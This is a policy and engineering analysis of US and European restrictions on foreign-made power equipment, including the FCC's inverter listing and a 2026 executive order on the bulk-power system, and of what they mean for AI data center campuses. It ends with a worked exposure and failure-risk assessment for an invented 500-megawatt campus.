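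The government would also have to decide which campuses to include. The Energy Secretary can already designate a site as critical to national defense, and the Justice Department's statement about Grok's work at Colossus 2 suggests that an AI campus might qualify. But a company can move an AI model to another campus much faster than it can replace a transformer, so the government would have to revise its list often or include every campus that might take over the work.

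### The FCC's ban on new foreign inverter models

Inverters emit radio signals, so they generally need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On July 28, 2026, the FCC added foreign-produced inverters with remote communication to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a security risk. New models of these inverters can no longer get authorization, according to Baker Botts. Companies may still sell models that the FCC has already authorized, so the effect will grow slowly as those models go out of date.

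The decision followed an interagency group's finding that foreign firms might be able to switch off inverters remotely (FCC, July 2026). But the listing applies "regardless of the nationality of the producer" (quoted by Steptoe). SMA therefore can't sell a new model made in Germany without an exemption, while a Chinese-owned company that makes inverters in the United States might be free to sell them. The listing is reasonable protection against a cutoff of imports but a poor way to deal with remote access, which depends on which company makes the inverter rather than where it is made.

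A manufacturer can apply for conditional approval. Stoel Rives' *It Happened*, which predates a later revision, reports that an exemption depends on a commitment to manufacture in the United States rather than on security. It also reports that this route closes on January 1, 2028. Those conditions suggest that building American factories was a large part of the purpose.

The listing could also have stopped updates to inverters already in service. According to Stoel Rives, the FCC waived that restriction the same day for software changes but not hardware changes. The waiver preserves security fixes that owners might otherwise have lost, but it also lets manufacturers keep the update connection that helped cause the concern.

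The July definition seemed to include most UPS systems. It covered "bi-directional" devices that convert direct current to alternating current, or the reverse, and can communicate remotely. A UPS converts current both ways, and most models have a network connection.

On August 20, the FCC (2026) narrowed the definition to "utility-interactive" inverters under the UL 1741 safety standard, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCC Modifies Covered List Entry for Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026). Broadly, these are inverters that can run in parallel with the grid. An ordinary UPS is very probably not covered, because it takes power from the grid and sends none back. Some makers sell UPSs that can return stored energy to the grid, and these may be covered. Inverters in grid-connected battery storage systems are normally covered.

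The new definition includes inverters that can accept a communications part, even if none is installed, so manufacturers can't avoid the rule by leaving out the radio. That would include products with shared circuit boards, which the Energy Department gave as an innocent explanation for undocumented radios. The August revision also exempts inverters that qualify for a federal tax credit for American manufacturing. This presumably protects products made partly abroad and finished in the United States.

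The FCC is drafting another ban, on new Chinese optical transceivers for data centers, according to China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026). These devices send data through fiber-optic cables, so the ban would not affect power equipment.

### European limits on funding and remote access

The European Commission has limited EU funding for energy projects that use Chinese inverters. The limit reduces Chinese companies' sales but doesn't ban their products, and it doesn't affect an AI campus that a company builds with its own money.

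In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law that bars Chinese companies, and those from other countries Lithuania considers hostile, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Owners may keep Chinese hardware if nobody in those countries can send it commands.

Of these measures, the Lithuanian law best matches the risk of vendor remote access, and it doesn't make equipment scarcer. But blocking the declared connection would not stop an undocumented radio, and it might not defeat a lock in the inverter's software, such as the one Deye described. The owner also still depends on the manufacturer for spare parts and needs another safe way to install updates.

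### What the August 2026 order prohibits

The official text, in the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), has the number 14421. The White House website numbers the same order 14420, so law firms use both. A purchase, import, transfer or installation is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone initiated it after August 26, 2026.
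- The equipment is "foreign-produced" and in one of the listed categories.
- A foreign country or citizen has an interest in the property, for example through the supply contract.
- A company under the ownership, control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity" designed, made or supplied the equipment or a critical component, its software, or a related service.
- The Energy Secretary has determined that the transaction involves such a company and poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

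Until the Secretary makes that determination, the order does not prohibit any specific transaction. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the order is not a blanket ban but warns that buyers have no safe harbor while they wait. The department may rule on individual transactions before it publishes general rules.

The possible risks include sabotage, unauthorized access and "supply disruption". The Secretary could therefore block a transformer on the grounds that the United States depends too heavily on its maker, even if the transformer contains no electronics and he has found no implant or other way to control it from outside.

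The order covers China without naming it, by referring to the countries under a US arms embargo. Martin counts 24 of these, including China and Russia, and the Secretary can add others to the order. *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), a post on the blog of the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, suggests that nobody will know which countries the order covers until the department decides, but that is true only of the additions.

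The test covers more than Chinese companies. A Western company's subsidiary in China is under Chinese jurisdiction, so equipment from its factory could be covered. So could a Western product with a Chinese "critical component", a term the order doesn't define. The order also seems to cover equipment from a Chinese-owned factory in another country, such as Thailand, because the factory is still under Chinese ownership. However, Boucher, the Wood Mackenzie analyst, told Latitude Media that the order's effect on Chinese manufacturers with operations in other countries was an open question. The department will find it harder to trace the owners of every supplier.

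The order does not define "initiated", so it is also unclear when a transaction counts as having begun. Jereh's July contract came before the August 26 cutoff, but a later purchase under the same five-year agreement could count as a new transaction. The order also restricts installation, so it is unclear whether a company may install equipment next year that it ordered before the cutoff. The order applies "notwithstanding any contract", so an older agreement is not a complete defense.

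### Which parts of a campus the order covers

The order applies to the bulk-power system, which includes transmission lines of 69 kilovolts or more but excludes "facilities used in the local distribution of electric energy". The order's equipment list begins with "items used in bulk-power system substations, control rooms, or power generating stations". Neither definition clearly covers an AI campus.

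| Equipment | On the list? | Does the order probably apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer at a utility's transmission substation | Yes | Yes |
| Large power transformer at the campus's own substation | Yes | Probably, if the incoming line is 69 kilovolts or more |
| Distribution transformer near the server halls | No | No |
| Battery storage system behind the meter | Yes | Unclear; more likely if it exchanges power with the grid |
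| UPS in a server hall | Yes, if it supports "critical infrastructure" | Unclear |
| Backup generator | Yes | Unclear |
| On-site gas plant that helps keep the grid reliable | Yes | Probably |
| On-site gas plant with no grid connection | Yes | Probably not |

The largest campuses normally connect to lines above 69 kilovolts. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the order does not make clear whether its 69-kilovolt threshold applies to anything besides lines. NERC's reliability standards generally start at 100 kilovolts, so a campus on a 69-kilovolt line could fall under the order but not those standards.

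A private substation is harder to classify. The argument for including its high-voltage part seems stronger than the argument for excluding it, because its breakers and largest transformers connect directly to the transmission network, and the events in Northern Virginia show that equipment on the customer's side can disturb that network. The owner could still argue that the substation belongs to local distribution because it serves only one customer. The equipment that carries power from the high-voltage part to the buildings looks much more like distribution.

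When the utility owns the substation, the campus developer might not choose the substation's equipment. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to find out who selects the equipment and who bears the consequences if it has to change.

The order's wording on UPS systems can be read in two ways. Grammatically, it covers a UPS only in a substation, control room or power station, which excludes one in a server hall. But the phrase "supporting critical infrastructure" would be odd if the order covered only equipment inside the grid. The government counts information technology among the critical sectors, and the order's findings mention data centers and AI, although they describe data centers as customers that depend on the grid rather than as parts of it. The narrow reading is somewhat better, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks data center UPS systems may raise "direct questions"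 under the order.

Backup generators raise the same problem. They were already on the 2020 list, which suggests that the list was originally meant for power stations and substations. The new list adds "small generators", inverters, batteries and UPS systems. An operator that buys hundreds of Chinese generators or UPS modules for a campus would be unwise to assume the department will choose the narrow reading.

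Distribution transformers are the clearest omission. The order covers only listed items, and the only transformers on the list are "substation transformers". Many of the units that xAI's affiliate imported were probably distribution transformers, so buying them today would probably be legal. Leaving them out is defensible if the aim is to protect against hackers, but they are the transformers for which American buyers depend most on China.

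### Equipment that companies assemble in the United States

The order defines "foreign-produced" as "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States". Read literally, this exempts any product assembled in the United States, whoever made the parts or wrote the software. Under the text, a transaction is prohibited only if the equipment is foreign-produced and a foreign company designed, developed, manufactured or supplied it. Davis Wright Tremaine focuses on the second condition.

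This leaves a large gap, because a generator set that Jereh assembled at an American plant would not be "foreign-produced", even if Jereh wrote the control software in China. A Tesla Megapack built in California with Chinese cells would not count either. Excluding the Megapack makes sense because it uses Tesla's controls, but excluding the generator set makes much less sense.

The department could close part of the gap by restricting imports of the controls themselves, since the list includes industrial control systems but not battery cells. It could also use the Secretary's separate power to order the replacement of equipment that poses an "unacceptable risk to national security". Foley & Lardner notes that the order does not expressly limit this power to particular kinds or sources of equipment. According to Ampyx Cyber, the department has asked industry how it should define "foreign-produced",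 so the rules may be stricter than a literal reading of the order. If they are, the department would have to explain how the stricter definition fits the order's wording.

### Equipment already in service

The order allows the department to set conditions on equipment that owners acquired or installed before August 26, 2026. The department can require owners to identify, monitor, isolate, disconnect or remove that equipment. The 2020 order called only for recommendations about existing equipment.

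The department must first make the same findings about the supplier and the risk. Before it orders isolation, disconnection, replacement or removal, it must also consider the effect on reliability and safety, whether secure replacements are available, and whether essential service can continue. The average wait for a transformer is 2.5 years, so these requirements make the rapid removal of large transformers very unlikely. Installing new firmware, changing remote access or replacing a controller would be much faster.

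For equipment already in use, the order covers anything "foreign manufactured or operated" but defines neither term. Remote monitoring or servicing by a Chinese company might count as foreign operation. American assembly may therefore give a machine that was already running in August less protection from the order than it gives one bought in October.

The order offers no compensation and no relief from federal deadlines if a forced replacement delays a project (Clifford Chance, 2026). Martin reports that in 2020 the deputy energy secretary said federal regulators were working on a plan to compensate utilities. A company that owns its campus equipment would have no electricity customers to share the replacement cost with, although its investors may have put the risk on the developer, as investors did in 2020.

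### The missing rules

On September 9, 2026, the Department of Energy asked the public how it should carry out the order, with comments due a month later. The questions covered the meaning of the order's main terms, ways to assess risk, and possible lists of approved equipment and vendors, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). The department's *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) announced an online briefing for September 16.

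The department asked which facts owners record about each installed device, such as its firmware version, remote connections and replacement time, and which facts are commonly missing. It also asked how well measures short of removal work, including separating networks, installing new firmware and changing service providers, and how it could check that they keep working. Officials are at least considering ways to leave the hardware in place and change who controls it.

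The implementing rules are due on December 24, 2026, but the department had published none by December 5. It had 11 weeks after the comment deadline to write them. In 2020 it had 150 days for a similar task and never finished. The current order requires rules only "as needed", so the department could meet the deadline with brief rules and decide the hard questions case by case. Recommendations on federal purchasing are due in February 2027.

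An approved list would probably help AI developers the most, because they could check before buying a transformer whether it is acceptable and with which controls. But Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that the department still has to decide how it would review and revoke approvals, and the order allows it to restrict even approved products later. Martin recalls that in 2020 the responsible official expected that designing the approval process alone would take five months.

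### The case for the order and the objections

The order gives little evidence. It asserts that foreign actors are increasingly exploiting weaknesses in the grid but gives no example, and it refers only to backdoors that equipment "might" contain. The better argument for the order is preventive. A campus may keep its transformers and generators for decades, and removing them later would cost far more than choosing a different supplier now. The Deye shutdown is one reason not to rely on a supplier's goodwill, and proof of sabotage might not emerge until a war.

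Industry objects mainly on practical grounds. In Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos*, lawyers said compliance could make projects slower and more expensive. The effect depends on how many suppliers the department excludes. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the market is about 15 percent short of power transformers, and Chinese companies supplied very roughly 8 percent of the largest ones in 2024. If all the Chinese units disappeared and nobody replaced them, the shortage would grow to a little over 20 percent. The real figure could be higher because Chinese imports have risen since 2024, or lower because other foreign makers are expanding.

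The effect on household electricity bills may be small. One person interviewed in Utah by Deseret News (2026) argued that rates would not rise if the government restricted only high-risk products, meaning inverters for wind, solar and batteries, because these are mostly outside the utility's own system. The local utility, Rocky Mountain Power, also did not seem to expect higher rates, because it had started removing foreign security threats years earlier. Neither point helps an AI developer much, because the inverters outside a utility's system may be inside a data center campus's, and many data centers did not spend those years moving away from Chinese suppliers.

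Manufacturers are more worried about uncertainty. Bridget Bartol of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association told Utility Dive that software raises many questions about what it means for a Chinese company to have "designed and developed" a product. One device may contain code from a dozen suppliers, and its manufacturer may not know where each supplier's programmers work. The department could make this manageable by focusing on software that can change settings or stop the equipment. If it demands the full history of every component, companies may avoid safe products.

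A deeper objection is that the government is judging equipment by geography. Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reports that stakeholders supported the order's aim but wanted restrictions based on what equipment does and can do. The attack in Poland and Benich and colleagues' argument about control layers both support this view.

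This criticism fits the FCC's decision better than the August 2026 order. The FCC excludes a new German inverter because of its factory's location and offers an exemption in return for American manufacturing. The order at least requires a finding about risk, and it allows the department to approve equipment with safeguards. Still, function can't be the only test, because two identical controllers pose different risks if only one maker's government can order it to misuse them. Under the most sensible rule, regulators would check first whether the equipment can take commands and then who could send them. The order lets the department write such a rule but doesn't require it to.

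After the order, the Chinese analyst Xiang Ligang replied that the Energy Department's own January analysis had found nothing malicious. This is a fair answer to claims that inspectors have proved there are backdoors in Chinese inverters, but it doesn't address concerns about ordinary remote access or dependence on Chinese supply. The department now has to decide which Chinese products pose an undue risk. If it relies on claims of hidden hardware, it will have to explain what it has learned since January.

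## A worked exposure assessment for a 500-megawatt campus

No AI campus has published enough about its power equipment for an outsider to calculate its exposure, so this section uses an invented campus to show the method. The campus needs 500 megawatts around the clock. The utility supplies up to 300 megawatts, and ten on-site gas generator sets of 25 megawatts each supply the other 200, with two sets to spare. All the power reaches the server halls through five main transformers of 125 MVA each. A 100-megawatt battery storage system smooths the load swings of AI training, and 800 UPS modules power the servers during short interruptions. For simplicity, the example assumes no standby diesel generators and treats one MVA as one megawatt.

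The campus bought each kind of equipment from a single vendor, as a developer in a hurry might.

| Equipment | Controller? | Outside connection? | Units sharing one vendor | Time to replace | Megawatts lost if all stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main transformers | Only in the tap changers and monitors | Yes, from the monitors | 5 | 3 years | 500 |
| Gas generator sets | Yes | Yes, for diagnostics | 10 | 16 months | 200 |
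| Battery storage system | Yes | Yes, to a cloud platform | 25 inverters | 9 months | 0 directly; perhaps 200 |
| UPS modules | Yes | Yes, for servicing | 800 | 6 months | Up to 500 |

The three-year wait for a transformer is a little longer than the recent average. The 16 months match what Jereh's joint venture promised for its largest order, and the last two times are guesses.

Losing the battery removes no supply, because it generates no electricity. But without it, the gas generators might be unable to follow the swings in power demand from training, and the campus would then have to run without those generators or change how it trains. The UPS figure is a worst case, because many UPS systems can pass incoming power around a failed module.

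The energy lost depends on both of the last two columns. A firmware fault that stopped every UPS module for a day would lose 500 megawatts × 24 hours, or 12 gigawatt-hours. Wrecking all the gas sets would remove only 200 megawatts, but over 16 months the loss would reach about 2,300 gigawatt-hours. Whether an attack ruins the machines or only stops them therefore matters more than how many megawatts are lost on the first day.

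### How often two transformers would fail

Losing one main transformer costs the campus nothing, because the other four can carry 500 megawatts. Losing two leaves 375 megawatts, and the campus is 125 megawatts short until a replacement arrives:

125 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 3 years ≈ 3.3 million megawatt-hours, or 3.3 terawatt-hours

That is a quarter of the campus's electricity for three years. Suppose each transformer has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. The chance that two or more fail in the same year is one minus the chances of no failures and of exactly one:

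1 − 0.99^5 − (5 × 0.01 × 0.99^4) ≈ 0.001

So it happens in about 0.1 percent of years, or once in a thousand.

However, this estimate leaves out cases where a second transformer fails a year or two after the first, while the campus is still waiting for the replacement. The chance that some transformer fails in a given year is about 5 percent. The chance that one of the remaining four fails during the next three years is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 percent. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.6 percent a year, nearly six times the earlier estimate. The shortage would end sooner in these cases, after about a year and a half on average, because the first replacement would already be on order.

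The 1 percent assumption is cautious. *Analysis of AC Transformer Reliability*, from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, counted 1,204 major failures in data from 66 utilities covering more than 425,000 transformer-years, or about 0.28 percent a year. The rate rose only slightly with age, so treating it as constant is a fair approximation. But those transformers were run by utilities, and CIGRE had too few years of data to draw conclusions about solar and wind farms. Large AI campuses are newer still, and their load swings may wear transformers out faster.

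### When the failures have one cause

Five transformers from one factory may share a bad batch of insulation or a design error, so their failures may not be independent. A fire in one can also spread to the others, since each contains thousands of liters of oil.

Nuclear engineers have measured how often redundant machines fail together. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe the usual method, which divides the number of events that disabled exactly *k* machines in a group by the number of all failure events:

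α*ₖ* = *nₖ* ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *nₘ*)

Here *m* is the size of the group. For pairs of electric pumps at US nuclear plants, α₂ for failure to start is about 1.1 percent, so roughly one failure in 90 affected both pumps. Emergency diesel generators are similar. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) reports six shared events and about 497 independent failures, which give estimates for pairs of 0.3 to 1.6 percent.

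Nobody has published such a figure for transformers at AI campuses. Borrowing 1 percent from the pumps and generators gives the last row of this table:

| How the campus loses two transformers | Chance per year if 1% of units fail annually | Chance per year at CIGRE's 0.28% |
|---|---|---|
| Two fail independently in the same year | 0.1% | 0.008% |
| A second fails during the three-year wait | 0.6% | 0.05% |
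| One ordinary cause disables two | 0.05% | 0.01% |

If transformers behave like pumps, ordinary shared faults would thus be a minor part of the risk. A common-cause failure with an annual probability above 0.1 percent would be more likely than coincidence to disable two transformers in one year. Above 0.6 percent, it would be more likely than all the independent failures together.

A shared failure can matter at lower odds than these because it might disable all five transformers. If the campus had no power for three years, it would lose about 13 terawatt-hours, eight times the loss in a typical case of two overlapping independent failures. Such a failure would account for most of the expected loss if its probability exceeded about 0.07 percent a year, or once in 1,400 years.

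The nuclear data can't be used to estimate whether sabotage is that likely, because they cover design errors, bad maintenance and extreme weather but no deliberate human actions. A serious conflict between the United States and China is surely more likely than once in 1,400 years, but an attacker would still need a way to destroy the transformers. That is hard if another company supplies the tap-changer controls and the campus keeps them off outside networks. If the transformer maker can send commands to those controls, the campus has much less reason to assume that the risk is below the threshold.

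Software needs separate treatment. Ma and colleagues distinguish identical programs that fail in the same way from a single digital failure that disables several machines. The invented campus is exposed to both in its gas plant, where ten generator sets run the same control software under one plant controller. Statistics on pairs of generators are of little use in assessing that controller. If it can stop all ten sets, the chance of losing the whole plant is at least the chance that it fails or that someone misuses it.

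### The Energy Department's tiers

In the January 2026 analysis that reported its inverter inspections, the Energy Department also recommended that operators take a tiered approach to components from countries it considers "foreign entities of concern". According to pv magazine, the tier depends on whether there are concerns about foreign ownership, control or influence over the manufacturer and over the integrator. The protections the department lists include detailed firmware analysis and using US-based companies for operation and maintenance.

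Idaho National Laboratory worked out a more specific version for batteries in 2024. For Chinese equipment, it lists firmware analysis and a ban on outside communications, even when the integrator is American. If the integrator is foreign, it adds that a different company should own and operate the site. Secure design is on the list even when both the equipment and the integrator are American.

Suppose the gas generators on the invented campus come from a Chinese-owned packager that also services them, and the batteries have Chinese cells but an American integrator. The gas generators would get the strictest treatment and the batteries the next strictest. This ranking seems right, although neither document was written for gas turbines.

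The tiers work less well for the main transformers. A bare transformer from a Chinese-owned factory would fall in a strict tier, but it has no firmware to analyze and no communications to ban. The operator needs to know what the equipment can do before the tier is much help in choosing protections.

### Protections from cheapest to most expensive

An inventory mostly takes staff time. Ampyx Cyber lists what the department has asked owners about each device, including its maker, country of manufacture, firmware version, remote connections and whether the maker still supports it. An inventory doesn't stop attacks by itself, but the campus has to know about a connection before it can close it. Missing information from suppliers can leave the inventory incomplete. Makers' documents may not list every radio, and Idaho National Laboratory found that sellers commonly do not disclose who made a storage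 system's battery management electronics.

The next step is to disable unused radios and vendor links. Turning off a radio in the settings is inexpensive, but it works only if the device's own software applies the setting. Removing the radio is more certain, though the owner should check the warranty first. Neither method would stop a timer inside the equipment or a license check like the one Deye described.

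Battery makers' fire monitoring is a reason to keep some links open, and investigators have often required the makers to provide the data. Idaho National Laboratory says the safety benefit can outweigh the cyber risk. One-way monitoring preserves most of that benefit by using a device that physically lets data out of the site but not in, so the maker can see a cell overheating but cannot send a command. The campus then has to install updates by hand, and a hidden radio would bypass the device. The maker can still learn about the campus's work from the readings.

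Firmware analysis is slower and needs specialists. They can find fixed passwords, unexplained functions and connections to unknown servers, but they can still miss a disguised flaw or one introduced by a later update. In 2020, Russian state hackers put malicious code into a routine update from SolarWinds, whose network management software many organizations use. Benich and colleagues recount that the update reached thousands of customers through the company's trusted channel. The campus should test each update on one spare controller before installing it on the rest.

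A security certificate can save the campus some of this work. SunSpec Alliance, an industry group that certifies inverters, rates its own programs as strong on encryption and secure remote communications in *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance* (2026). These features protect against outsiders impersonating the manufacturer but not against harmful commands from the manufacturer itself.

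Witnessed factory tests are the first protection on the list that does much for a transformer's core and windings. The best time to inspect these parts is before workers lower them into the steel tank. Electric Energy Online (2025) describes a transformer that failed in service because the blocks supporting its coils were out of line. Such a transformer can pass its factory tests and still be too weak to withstand mechanical stress. At one manufacturer, only 10 percent of customers did their own inspection before the parts went into the tank. However, a witness sees the transformer on only one day and would probably miss a change inside a chip or tampering during shipping.

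US-based maintenance removes a foreign supplier's regular access to the site, which can otherwise continue long after the sale. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the Chinese inverter maker Sungrow supplied parts for the Chisholm Grid battery in Fort Worth, Texas, and then maintained it under a long-term agreement. An American contractor would still need the manufacturer's updates and perhaps its help with difficult faults. American technicians could also infect a site by accident, as a manufacturer's technician did in a case the laboratory mentions. His laptop picked up malware from a hotel's internet connection and passed it to a renewable energy site when he plugged it in.

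Buying from several vendors limits how much one bad product can take down. The benefit depends on the split:

- With all five transformers from one vendor, a shared failure can cost 500 megawatts.
- With three from one vendor and two from another, the most it can cost is 250.
- With a split of two, two and one among three vendors, the most is 125.
- With five vendors, losing any one vendor's transformer costs nothing.

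Mixing transformer brands takes extra engineering time and separate stocks of parts, and the transformers must still match closely enough electrically to share the load. Different brands may also contain the same tap changer. Reliance on shared suppliers is a worse problem for batteries. Idaho National Laboratory examined a 2024 list of leading energy storage suppliers and found that 65 percent had headquarters in China. Every supplier on the list, including the American ones, had a Chinese source for its battery management system, power conversion system or inverters.

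Using several vendors doesn't prevent the campus's own staff from making the same mistake on several machines, either. Of the six shared generator failures in the data that Degonish used, two came from design or manufacturing errors, two came from poor maintenance or procedures, and two began with faults inside the machines.

A spare transformer is expensive, but it greatly reduces the risk from independent failures. With a sixth unit, the campus would lose capacity only if three failed. At a 1 percent annual failure rate, the chance of this is about 0.002 percent a year, a fiftieth of the chance of losing two out of five. If the sixth comes from the same factory, it may have the same defect as the others, so the risk from a shared cause hardly changes. Keeping it disconnected would at least protect it from a malicious command, and the campus could fit it with clean controls before using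 it. A spare of another make would protect against more shared causes, but it could replace only 125 megawatts of lost capacity.

Replacing the equipment costs the most. Idaho National Laboratory cites an original estimate of about $4 billion and four years for the federal program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks, but by 2024 the program was short by more than $3 billion and most of the affected companies had not finished. The invented campus could replace its transformers one at a time without losing power because it needs only four to run, but it would have no spare during each exchange. The new equipment could still have ordinary software flaws, as did the European and American products that hackers exploited in Poland.

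### A bare transformer, a battery cell or a generator controller

The best order for buying these protections depends on which item is Chinese. The ratings below are judgments for a campus that buys its other equipment, including all other controls, from suppliers it trusts.

| Protection | Bare transformer | Battery cell | Generator controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Some help | Some help, for recalls | Essential |
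| Closing radios and vendor links | None | None | Large |
| One-way monitoring | None | None | Large |
| Firmware analysis | None | None | Moderate |
| Witnessed factory tests | Large | Moderate, with samples from each batch | Small |
| US-based maintenance | Small | Small | Large |
| Mixed vendors | Large | Moderate | Moderate |
| Spares | Large for accidents, small for shared defects | Moderate | Large, if stored with clean firmware |
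| Replacement | A last resort | Rarely worthwhile | Often practical |

A bare transformer contains no firmware, so the cheap digital protections do nothing for it, and the campus should spend its money on factory inspections and a spare of another make. If it has already installed five Chinese transformers, the spare is more useful than the inspections. Removing a working bare transformer over fears about firmware would be a mistake.

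A battery cell can't receive a command either, but it can catch fire. The operator should test samples, separate the containers so that a fire doesn't spread, and ensure that trusted management electronics can disconnect a bad group of cells. Switching to another cell maker could increase the fire risk. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that about 70 other suppliers would remain if the six companies on the Pentagon's battery blacklist left the market, and says many of those suppliers have limited safety records.

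A buyer usually can't replace a storage system's management electronics with another company's, because vendors sell these systems as linked sets of components. Buyers should therefore insist on trusted electronics before the purchase. The laboratory wants standards that would let trusted controls work with foreign cells, which would make later changes easier.

The order is reversed for the generator controller. The campus should first cut the vendor's standing connection, then ask whether the turbine maker or another trusted company can supply a replacement. Designing and testing one could take months, because it has to protect the turbine as well as run it, but that should still be much quicker than waiting 16 months for new generator sets.

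If the campus could afford only one early project, it should probably start with the gas plant's controls. They have a vendor connection and run 200 megawatts of supply, and better access rules would cost little. The UPS modules are a close second because they affect all 500 megawatts, though they probably have a bypass. The transformers would come first only if their maker also supplied the tap-changer controls and could reach them remotely, or if an inspection had found a shared defect.

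### What an outsider cannot find out

An outsider who tried to fill in the same table for a real campus could complete very little of it. Customs records may reveal that transformers came from China, and an environmental permit may list the generators. Other important facts are normally confidential:

- who made the controllers and wrote their firmware
- which vendor connections are open, and whether they can carry commands
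- whether the controllers share a network with other equipment
- how many installed units have the same vendor, factory batch or software version
- who maintains the equipment, and what access the contract gives them
- which spares are on the site
- whether the UPS systems have a working bypass
- how much of its work the company could move to another campus

The owner has good reason to keep some of this secret, because a list of open connections would also help an attacker. But the owner may not know all of it either, because some makers of battery management systems are undisclosed.

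The gaps greatly affect the result. Suppose customs records showed two 125 MVA Chinese transformers arriving at the invented campus. If one was in service and the other in storage, the campus would lose no computing from a defect in both. If both were in service, it would lose 125 megawatts. And if all five transformers had tap-changer controls from the same company, a fault in those controls could shut down the full 500 megawatts, even if the other three transformers came from Ohio.
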